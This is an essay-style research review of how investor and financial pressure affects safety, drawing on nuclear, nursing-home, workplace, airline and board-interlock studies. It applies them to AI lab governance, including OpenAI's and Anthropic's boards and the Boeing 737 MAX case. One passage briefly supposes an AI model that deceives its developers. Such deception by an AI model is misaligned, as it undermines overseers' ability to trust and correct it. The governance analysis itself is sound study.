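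The evidence for the safety improvement has proved fragile. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai re-examined the effect on emergency shutdowns and found it much smaller after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008, so it could easily have been due to chance. Hausman responded in the same journal in *Comment* (2019). The gain in output has held up better, since Karney reproduced it with additional years of data in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019).

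The most cautious conclusion is that the new owners ran the reactors harder without any detectable loss of safety. This is evidence against the idea that profit-seeking owners always cut safety, but it does not show that they improve it. It is also weak evidence about disasters because, as Hausman pointed out, researchers cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe and have to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller events they can count.

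### Private equity in nursing homes and factories

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when these firms bought American nursing homes. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes from 2000 to 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms acquired in 128 deals. The analysis included 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

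In a plain difference-in-differences comparison, the chance that a patient would die during the stay or in the following 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average. But the homes also took in healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide a decline in care.

To get around this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home nearby. For each patient, they compared the distance to the nearest home owned by private equity with the distance to the nearest other home. Of the patients for whom the private equity home was relatively close, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those for whom it was relatively far, but the two groups were almost identical in age, sex and health. Distance worked a little like a lottery that sent similar patients to different owners. Estimated this way, going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance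 of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average. Gupta and colleagues calculated that this amounted to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

The changes in staffing suggest how this could happen. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and use the toilet, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work. Deaths rose by about 14% among lower-risk patients and 8% among higher-risk ones, perhaps because the lower-risk patients depended more on the assistants. Families can easily overlook slightly slower responses to call bells when they choose a home.

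The 11% estimate has two main weaknesses. First, it applies most directly to patients who go to the closest home, who may be less able than others to judge quality. However, a further analysis gave a similar average for all patients in the sample. Second, private equity firms chose which homes to buy, and the homes they did not buy might have responded differently to a buyout. Gupta and colleagues also cite less negative research, including studies in which homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better during the COVID-19 pandemic, and one in which private equity increased the availability of nurses in competitive markets but reduced it in concentrated ones.

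Factory and warehouse workers seem to have become safer after private equity buyouts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 13,452 workplaces to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought. They compared these workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. Over the four years after a purchase, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers, from about 6.7, a drop of 11% to 15%. Inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

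The new owners appear to have gained from the fall in injuries. Companies whose injuries fell more were more likely to return to the stock market later, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Yet the fall in injuries was unrelated to whether the new owners replaced the chair, added directors or put their own executives on the board, and it was smaller when they replaced the chief executive. This is some evidence against the view that investors affect safety mainly through board seats, though a list of directors does not show what the board asked managers to do.

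Part of the conflict between these studies comes from their different baselines. Gupta and colleagues compared private equity with other for-profit owners of nursing homes, so they measured the effect of one kind of investor, not of the profit motive itself. Cohn and colleagues studied publicly traded companies whose purchase both ended quarterly forecasts and brought in a new owner. Injuries fell more at these companies than at ones that were already private. The improvement was also larger where many analysts had followed the company, or where institutions that traded quickly had held a lot of its stock.

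Cohn and colleagues think buyouts may have had this effect by reducing short-term pressure, but they call this speculative because such companies may differ in other ways. It is also hard to reconcile with Bradley, Mao and Zhang's finding that analysts are good for safety. If pressure from forecasts is the reason, a stock-market listing should have the opposite effect to a buyout, though not necessarily of the same size, since a buyout also brings in an owner who watches operations closely.

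### Companies short of money

Investors can also affect safety through how much money they provide and on what terms. Injuries fell less after buyouts that put more debt on the company, which fits earlier work. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied 43,721 yearly records from workplaces at 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher.

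Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between workplaces could not explain the link between debt and injuries. Current injuries also had no connection with debt in later years, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. They still warned against treating the link as strong evidence of cause, because something else might have changed at the same companies.

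They therefore looked at three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The financial crisis hurt companies with large debts due just as loans became scarce. Changes in oil prices gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses. Injuries broadly fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A typical large increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Each event affected different companies, so a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence. The oil test was the weakest, with only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies.

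Cohn and Wardlaw argued that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. But cutting it did not obviously make shareholders richer. Companies whose injury rates were typically one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. A company that needs money this year may give up safety spending that would have benefited its owners over ten years.

Airlines show a similar link, even though a crash is impossible to hide. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose modelled each airline's expected accidents as its number of flights multiplied by an accident rate that could vary with its profits, experience and routes. The model used profits from the year before the accidents, so the cost of those accidents could not have lowered them. Less profitable airlines had more accidents,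 particularly the smaller ones.

The main difficulty was that accidents are rare. The average airline had 0.165 fatal accidents a year, so Rose combined them with non-fatal ones, which brought the average to 1.35. Reliably detecting a 12% difference in accident rates would take roughly 1,200 accidents in each group compared. At the rate in Rose's sample, 35 airlines would take about 200 years to have that many fatal accidents. Less serious incidents are more common, but Rose trusted those figures less, partly because careful airlines may report more of them. Comparisons of AI labs by the number of incidents they disclose have the same problem.

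Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that the airlines were safest when their financial results were far above or far below their goals. Each 10% above or below the goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This conflicts with the idea that poorer airlines are always more dangerous, but it closely resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding that the most injuries happen when a target is just within reach.

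### Whether visible harm explains the conflict

One possible explanation for the studies' conflicting results is that financial pressure reduces safety when the harm is hard to see or falls on other people, and improves it when an accident quickly stops the company from earning money. This explanation comes from the nuclear and nursing-home studies, so they are not independent evidence for it. The other studies give it mixed support.

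| Setting | Source of pressure | Who is hurt | Does harm quickly cut revenue? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Sale to profit-seeking owners | Staff and neighbours | Yes | None detected, or better |
| Nursing homes | Private equity purchase | Patients | Seldom | Worse |
| Workplaces of listed companies | Forecast just within reach | Workers | Seldom | Worse |
| Workplaces of listed companies | Private equity purchase | Workers | Seldom | Better |
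| Workplaces of listed companies | More debt | Workers | Seldom | Worse |
| Airlines | Low profits | Passengers and crew | Yes | Worse |

The best support comes from within Caskey and Ozel's study, where the kind of harm stays the same and only its cost to the company changes. They described the cost of injuries as "opaque and indirect", since it may appear later as slower recruitment or higher wages. Injury rates were lower in three settings where someone outside management noticed injuries or charged the company for them. Among companies that met or just beat their forecasts, rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and 4.8% lower in states where employers pay high premiums to insure workers against injury. Companies that relied more on government contracts also had fewer injuries, and governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records.

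The pattern was similar in the nursing-home study, where quality fell mainly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. When the government pays, a home loses less by disappointing patients, especially those who cannot judge the care or move elsewhere.

Buyouts are harder to explain this way. Workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies, though the injuries were presumably just as hard to see as before. It is plausible that the new owners collected better information and expected future buyers to examine the safety record. But if the definition of "visible" can change after each result, the explanation would fit almost any result.

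Airlines are a more serious problem for the idea that visibility is enough to make managers careful. A crash frightens away passengers and destroys an expensive aircraft, so on that view low profits should have made airline managers more careful. But a struggling airline may be unable to afford maintenance that its managers know is worth paying for, or it may be so close to bankruptcy that it has little left to lose. Hausman had a similar worry about reactors that were about to close, because their owners would have no future profits to protect.

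The explanation therefore needs at least one more condition. Investors are likely to support safety when an accident would cost them money and the company has enough cash and time to make safety improvements. This version fits the table better, but it is more complicated, and there are only a few industries to test it on.

Regulation also complicates the comparison. Hausman thought the incentive to avoid shutdowns depended heavily on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running for profit until something broke. The nuclear result is therefore evidence about profit-seeking owners under strict supervision, whereas Caskey and Ozel excluded regulated companies from their sample.

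### Which side AI development falls on

The effect of investor pressure on safety at AI labs probably depends on the kind of failure. An outage or a bad result for a business customer resembles a stopped reactor, because it quickly costs the lab money. A model's contribution to a rare catastrophe is more like poor care in a nursing home, because the people at risk cannot easily detect it. For that kind of harm, the studies give more reason to expect investor pressure to reduce safety than to increase it.

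The comparison with reactors is especially weak for the worst harms. *Coping with nuclear power risks*, an article in *Nuclear Safety*, estimated that the expected cost to a reactor's owner from plant damage and lost power was large compared with the expected harm to the public. A serious accident destroys the reactor, but a model still works after someone has used it to cause harm, and the lab can keep selling it unless a government, a court or its own managers intervene. Even for reactors, Hausman thought the limited liability that Shavell described gave owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

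Hausman could reasonably assume that a plant with fewer fires and malfunctions was also less likely to have a meltdown, because both depend on the same equipment and maintenance. It is not clear that an AI model that makes fewer mistakes for customers is less likely to deceive its developers or help a terrorist. If reliability is only loosely related to these risks, good reliability figures could reassure investors about risks that the figures do not measure.

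It is hard to say whether the labs meet the other condition, financial pressure. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in the bank is not short of cash the way a struggling airline is, but it may have promised to spend far more than it earns. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that the danger would be greatest if funding suddenly stopped after the lab had made those commitments.

These findings come from other industries, so they support only modest confidence in conclusions about AI labs. Most researchers counted physical injuries within a year or so. Where they found harm, it was usually a 5% to 15% increase in something already common. An effect of that size would matter a great deal in a nursing home, but nobody knows whether the effect would be larger or smaller for a kind of accident that has never happened.

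If managers at a listed lab behave like those at the companies Caskey and Ozel studied, they will allow the least time for testing in quarters when the lab is within a few cents of its earnings forecast, and more when it is well ahead or has clearly missed. Outsiders could check part of this by comparing release dates and published test reports with the forecasts, although they would need many releases to tell a pattern from chance.

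## Studies of board membership and of directors shared between firms

If investors change how a lab treats safety, the most obvious way is through its directors. Cohn and colleagues' study of private equity buyouts gave some reason to doubt this, because the fall in injuries was unrelated to whether the new owners changed the board. Other researchers have looked more closely at who sits on boards. Some follow people who serve on several boards at once to see what spreads between the companies, and others ask whether companies with particular kinds of directors hurt fewer people.

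### How researchers measure interlocks

Two companies have an interlock when one person sits on both boards. Researchers list the directors of every large company in a country and connect each pair of companies that has a director in common. They can then count a company's connections, or the steps between it and any other company. Someone on n boards creates n(n − 1)/2 connections, so a person with two seats creates one and a person with nine creates 36. For most of the twentieth century, a few dozen people with many seats held the American network together.

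Directors who sit on many major American boards have almost disappeared. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, report that more than 90 directors sat on at least five major American boards in 1974. By 2012, only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote began opposing directors with more than six seats, and companies came to see well-connected directors as overstretched.

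Directors with two or three seats are still common. Shi's *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (2025) found that 79% of 9,053 listed American companies had shared a director with another at some point between 1994 and 2023. Among the larger companies in the S&P 1500, nearly 85% did so in the early 2010s, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025).

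Researchers have long disagreed about what effects shared directors have. *What Do Interlocks Do?* (Mizruchi, 1996) reviews competing accounts of why companies share directors and what results. A shared director may carry information between companies, such as how one of them handled a lawsuit. Seeing a practice at one company can also make it look normal at another, so that it spreads. Rivals could use a shared director to collude on prices. Or a company may appoint a well-known director only to reassure investors and customers, in which case the director may change nothing.

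Information and norms probably matter most for safety, and both could help or harm it. A director who had watched another company deal with a serious accident might ask harder questions, while one who had seen a company skip its tests without consequences might ask fewer.

### Practices that spread from board to board

Backdating stock options is a well-documented example. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a share costs $20 on 1 March and $30 on 1 April. A board that grants an option on 1 April but dates it 1 March gives the executive an immediate gain of $10 a share without recording it as pay.

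Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, reasoned that companies in many industries were unlikely to have invented a secret practice independently. They found that a company was more likely to start backdating stock options if one of its directors sat on the board of a company that had already done it. The increase was about a third of the average probability, so if the average were 9%, having such a director would add about 3 percentage points.

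Bizjak and colleagues found that, in addition to shared directors, sharing an auditor or a location with other backdating companies helped to explain which companies started backdating. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* found that the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher when a company's law firm had another client that did it, even after accounting for shared directors. There was little sign that independent boards or large institutional shareholders prevented the practice.

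Earnings manipulation shows a similar pattern. Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010), in *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, counted companies as manipulators if they later had to restate their accounts. Sharing a director with a company that was manipulating its earnings roughly doubled the odds that a company was doing so too, while sharing one with an honest company lowered them. The link was stronger when the shared director chaired the board or sat on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The later version of the paper adds that deliberate irregularities spread more strongly than errors, as one would expect if directors were learning from each other.

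Managers who want to manipulate earnings might also choose lax directors, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. Chiu and colleagues found that the link was no stronger when a director had arrived from a manipulating company. That counts against the idea that lax directors cause trouble wherever they go. But it also fits poorly with learning, since directors who had learned to manipulate earnings should have brought the practice with them. The link also weakened when they accounted for how companies and directors match.

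Shi used mandatory retirement ages for a cleaner test of whether shared directors lead companies to copy each other. Many boards make directors retire at a set age, often 72. The date a director reaches that age is unrelated to either company's plans, so if two companies copy each other less afterward, their shared director was probably the reason for the copying. Shi estimates that a shared director made a company about 1% more likely to copy another's large dividend increase or stock split, with smaller effects for first dividends and sales of new shares. Shi found no reliable effect on four other decisions, including share buybacks.

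Copying was stronger when outsiders made up most of the board, and when the shared director was a long-serving outsider with few other commitments. Shi attributes this to outsiders knowing less about the company and relying more on what they see elsewhere.

These effects are small, and older research may overstate how much directors matter now. Chu and Davis revisited the classic finding that companies adopt new governance practices when they have several connections to earlier adopters, and found that it no longer held.

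Investor pressure can also spread through shared directors. In a proxy contest, dissatisfied shareholders campaign for other shareholders' votes, often to elect their own candidates to the board. *Directors' career concerns* (Zhang, 2021) studied companies that shared a director with the target of such a contest. In the following year, these companies held less spare cash, paid more to shareholders and cut their chief executives' pay. The effects were stronger when the shared director was younger or about to face election, which suggests that directors were protecting their careers.

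Investors may therefore be able to influence a company without buying its shares, by frightening one of its directors at another company where that director also serves. Some of that influence was healthy, because the connected companies also manipulated their earnings less. Their loss of spare cash is more worrying, since Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose when companies lost cash. It is unknown whether the companies in Zhang's sample became more dangerous.

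### Whether shared directors affect safety

No study appears to have tested whether a shared director changes a company's accident rate. *The Positive Spillover Effects of Corporate Violations* (Ferrés and Marcet, 2024) comes closest. It examines companies that shared a director with an American company when a regulator announced a fine of more than $1 million against the latter. After an environmental fine, the connected companies' environmental ratings improved by 39% relative to similar companies without the connection. This was probably more than public relations, because the connected companies also broke fewer environmental rules later. The improvement was larger after bigger fines, and companies with limited resources were less likely to respond.

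Ferrés and Marcet did not find the same result for "social" violations, which combined workplace safety with discrimination and labour disputes: connected companies' social ratings did not improve after those fines. They suggest that directors can influence only policies that directly affect a company's operations, or that directors care more about the people affected by environmental damage. The category is too broad to settle whether directors carry lessons about safety from one board to another, because a director might well learn from a fatal accident but not from a dispute over hiring.

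Chen, De Silva and Slechten, in *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance*, rated each director's record by the share of plants under that director's oversight that had released toxic chemicals. They compared these records with releases from 18,941 American plants between 2000 and 2017. Companies preferred directors with clean records, so companies that already cared about pollution may have chosen like-minded people.

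To separate directors' influence from the choice of directors, Chen and colleagues looked at companies whose boards had not changed and whose own pollution had been stable. Only events at the other companies to which their directors were connected varied. Plants released less when those other companies had better records. This is the best evidence that directors spread good practices as well as bad ones. The finding may not apply easily to AI, because American plants must report their toxic releases every year in a standard form, which lets directors see which companies do better, while no comparable figures exist for near misses at AI labs.

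### Independent directors and the owners behind them

In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that independent directors form a majority of every listed company's board. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024), Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compare companies that had to change their boards with those that already complied. Relative to the companies that already complied, those that had to change had a fall in injury and illness rates of 9% of the average, and the chance that a workplace would break a federal safety standard fell by 17%.

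Because the stock exchanges forced the change, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of companies that chose their own boards. Guo and Wang also found a plausible way for boards to influence workplace safety. The affected companies spent more on safety relative to their sales and assets, and more of them tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets.

The improvement came mainly at companies where long-term investors with a record of favouring employees held a larger than usual share of the stock. Guo and Wang think that independent directors depend on shareholders' approval for their careers, and so correct managers who spend less on safety than shareholders want. If they are right, making a lab's directors more independent of its managers would also make them more responsive to its investors. This would improve safety if the investors wanted more of it, but could weaken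 safety if they wanted faster growth.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper covering the same period, reached the opposite result. It examined the many changes to American boards prompted by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and those with a new independent majority became less likely to reward executives for safety. The paper had suggested that outside directors might care more about current earnings.

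The two studies have conflicting findings on both the number of injuries and what boards did to executives' pay. They may have compared different companies or years, but until someone reconciles the findings, the proportion of independent directors on a lab's board is weak evidence of how safe the lab is.

### Women directors, technical experience and safety committees

WIA Report's *Adding Women to Corporate Boards Impacts the Efficiency of Product Recalls* (2020) describes a study of 4,271 recalls by 92 medical-product companies between 2002 and 2013, led by Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame. Companies with women on their boards announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a 35% reduction that implies about 52 days instead of 80. Companies with women on their boards were also less likely to hide minor defects that regulators would probably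 have missed.

Recall speed is a good measure to apply to AI labs because it shows how a company responds when it learns that a product is dangerous. A lab faces a similar choice when it finds a serious flaw in a model that customers are already using.

Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business reports that, at 266 companies from 2002 to 2011, workplaces were safer when more of the directors were women. The researchers think this is probably because women directors tend to consider a wider range of people, avoid risk more and favour complying with regulations. But it is hard to rule out that companies already becoming more careful also appointed more women. A rule that forced only some companies to appoint women would give a better test.

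There is less evidence about technical experience. Ferrés and Marcet cite a study in which European companies emitted less greenhouse gas if their directors had served on sustainability committees. This study and Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to think that experience with a specific hazard helps, presumably because a director who understands the hazard can tell a good answer from a merely reassuring one. But companies that care about a hazard are also more likely to recruit people who understand it, which could explain these results.

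Boards often create a safety committee after an accident, as Boeing's did in 2019 after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. Simply comparing companies with and without these committees could therefore be badly misleading, because it would make the committees look dangerous. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and found a "total lack of research on the basic mechanics" of how boards affect safety at work.

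Fan and Nguyen nevertheless want the law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. The proposal is reasonable, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, since nobody has shown that such committees prevent accidents. A committee's powers probably matter more than its existence. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's committee can stop the release of a model, a power that an advisory committee would lack.

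### Who sits on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company beneath it have separate boards, but most directors sit on both. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, founder and CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the custody bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw the appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for public investors. Two months later, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board.

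The table lists the directors OpenAI had at its restructuring in October 2025 who are not known to have left, and those it has added since. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, left in November 2025.

| OpenAI director | Occupation | Outside ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents | Sierra uses models from OpenAI and its rivals; former chair of Twitter |
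| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Personal investments in many technology companies |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Quora's Poe service sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Has served on the boards of Facebook and Pfizer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Career in government cybersecurity |
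| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock owns | BlackRock director; his firm invests in data centres with Microsoft |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Has served on several corporate boards |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank | Former partner at Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY | BNY is an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter (foundation only) | Professor of machine learning | Co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the safety of AI models |
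| Paul Christiano (foundation only) | AI safety researcher | Former OpenAI researcher; observer on the company's board |

Anthropic has a single board with seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out who held them in early October, shortly before the company went public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four directors. One of those four seats had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned.

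Palazzolo (2026) lists the directors' employers. Details of Reed Hastings's other boards come from Anthropic, and details of Chris Liddell's career come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

| Anthropic director | Occupation | Outside ties |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Co-founder with a large stake in the company |
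| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Co-founder with a large stake in the company |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital | Spark Capital is an Anthropic investor |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Has served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Official in the first Trump administration |
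| Vas Narasimhan | Runs the drug company Novartis | Answers to Novartis's shareholders |

Few of these people have experience in AI safety, defined here as having done research on preventing AI systems from causing harm or managed people who do it. Two of the eleven members of OpenAI's foundation board, Kolter and Christiano, have such experience. Neither has a vote on the company's board, and none of its nine voting directors has safety experience. Two of Anthropic's six directors do. Dario Amodei has published research on AI safety, and Daniela Amodei managed safety and policy teams at OpenAI. Both are executives with a great deal of money at stake.

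A looser definition would include experience with other serious hazards. Nakasone knows about cyberattacks, while Desmond-Hellmann and Narasimhan come from the drug industry, which must test its products on patients before selling them. Including them would raise the count to four of eleven on OpenAI's foundation board, two of nine on its company board and three of six at Anthropic. These counts indicate how many directors could recognise a technical problem without help, but not how many would act on one. Directors without technical training can still ask staff or outside experts for advice.

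Razavi is the only director on either list who works for a venture capital firm that has invested in the lab. Ties to customers are more common, especially at OpenAI. A director whose company depends on a lab's models has good reason to insist that they work reliably and keep data secure, but may also want new models quickly and cheaply. Such a director has no special reason to worry about rare catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people.

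Several lab directors also run listed companies or have spent their careers answering to shareholders. Zhang's findings suggest that pressure from those shareholders could affect how the directors act at the lab, even though an investor in Nubank or Novartis has no vote there. This is speculative, because Zhang studied listed companies rather than labs controlled by a nonprofit or trust.

### The ban on shared directors at competing companies

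OpenAI and Anthropic cannot share a director. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies. It applies when both companies do business across state lines, both exceed a size threshold that any frontier lab passes, and an agreement between them not to compete would be illegal. It exempts companies whose competing sales are very small. Shi notes that companies usually resolve a violation by removing the shared director.

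The ban on rivals sharing directors exists to stop them from coordinating prices or exchanging commercial secrets. It also prevents a shared director from telling one lab about a dangerous incident at another, so labs that want to share such lessons need another channel. People can still move between labs over time. Christiano, for example, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, years before joining OpenAI's foundation.

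A lab and its investors can become competitors after they start sharing a director. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and Microsoft director, sat on OpenAI's board while Microsoft was its main investor. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. By then, Microsoft was selling its own AI products.

Microsoft regained a link to OpenAI's board in November 2023, when OpenAI gave it an observer seat after Altman returned as chief executive. Observers can usually read the board's papers and speak at its meetings. They normally owe the company no fiduciary duty, so unlike directors, they can put their employer's interests first. Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers observers.

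Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying that the new board had made significant progress and that its role as an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining its partnership with OpenAI at the time, so the legal risk may have mattered as much as its confidence in the board.

### Influence without a seat

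Microsoft probably lost little influence when it lost its observer seat, because it had shown its power before it had one. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had neither a director nor an observer there, but it offered to hire him and his colleagues. Fan and Nguyen describe how nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to leave, writing that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone. The offer made their threat credible, though it didn't create their anger at the board.

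A large investor can exert the same kind of pressure less visibly. It may supply the computing power on which a lab trains its models, sell the lab's products to its own customers, or decide whether to join the next funding round. Managers who know this may avoid decisions the investor would dislike without being asked, and that influence would not appear in board votes or minutes.

Contracts can also give an investor rights that a list of directors does not show. According to loops, under some earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director whom investors elected. The charter in force in October 2026 no longer contained that rule, but loops thought another unpublished agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

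Christiano now has an observer seat on the company's board, the kind of seat that Microsoft gave up. Microsoft's influence came from its money, its servers and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff, while Christiano's comes from his vote on the foundation's board, which can appoint and remove every director of the company. His presence could make the company's board more careful if its members believe the foundation would use that power.

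## Boeing: what the investigations and board records show

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Congress and shareholders then obtained the company's emails, surveys and board papers, so outsiders can follow several of its decisions in detail. Documents support some of the popular account that financiers took over a company of engineers and cut corners to enrich shareholders. Other parts of that account are inference, and there are several competing explanations.

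### From the merger to the door plug

In 1997, Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas, which had paid more attention to financial performance than Boeing had. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. In 2001, Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where its airliner division was based, to Chicago. Phil Condit, the chief executive at the time, wanted the distance. *Boeing 737 MAX*, by Larcker and Tayan, quotes him as saying that a head office near a main business inevitably gets drawn into its daily operations.

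Airbus announced the A320neo in December 2010, with new engines that used up to 15% less fuel. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft it had first sold in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft until November 2020.

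In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA then limited 737 production to 38 planes a month and did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. In December 2025, Boeing bought back most of Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage maker it had sold in 2005.

### How the aircraft came to depend on one sensor

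The 737 sits low, so larger engines would not fit in the old position under its wings. Longer landing gear would have made room, but Boeing would also have had to redesign the wings and fuselage. Boeing moved the engines forward instead, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. To correct this, engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

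The fullest account of these decisions is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews. They found several occasions when someone at Boeing had seen part of the danger:

- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds.
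- In December 2015, an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not.
- In August 2017, Boeing found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, and went on delivering aircraft without telling airlines.

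Boeing's engineers recorded the test pilot's result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee's staff found no evidence that anyone passed it to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

A contract with Southwest Airlines helps to explain why. In December 2011, Boeing promised the airline a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the discount could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option. The programme's chief engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

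The documents show that this objective affected particular decisions. In 2013, managers rejected a backup measure of airspeed because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes, presenting it as new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the added power. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

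It is less certain that the contract led Boeing to make MCAS rely on a single sensor. The aircraft already had two, which the redesigned MCAS now compares, so Boeing did not save the cost of a second one. The committee's staff attributed the choice to false assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a failure. Pressure to keep changes small may have discouraged engineers from testing those assumptions, but that is an inference. A company with no outside shareholders could have made the same technical mistake.

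### Deadlines and the people who reported problems

Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room for milestones such as the first flight. The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, called it an "excitement generator" and said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". Larcker and Tayan report that engineers were producing drawings at about double the normal pace. After the MAX first flew in 2016, Boeing gave Teal a stock award for keeping to the schedule. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding speed in this way can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

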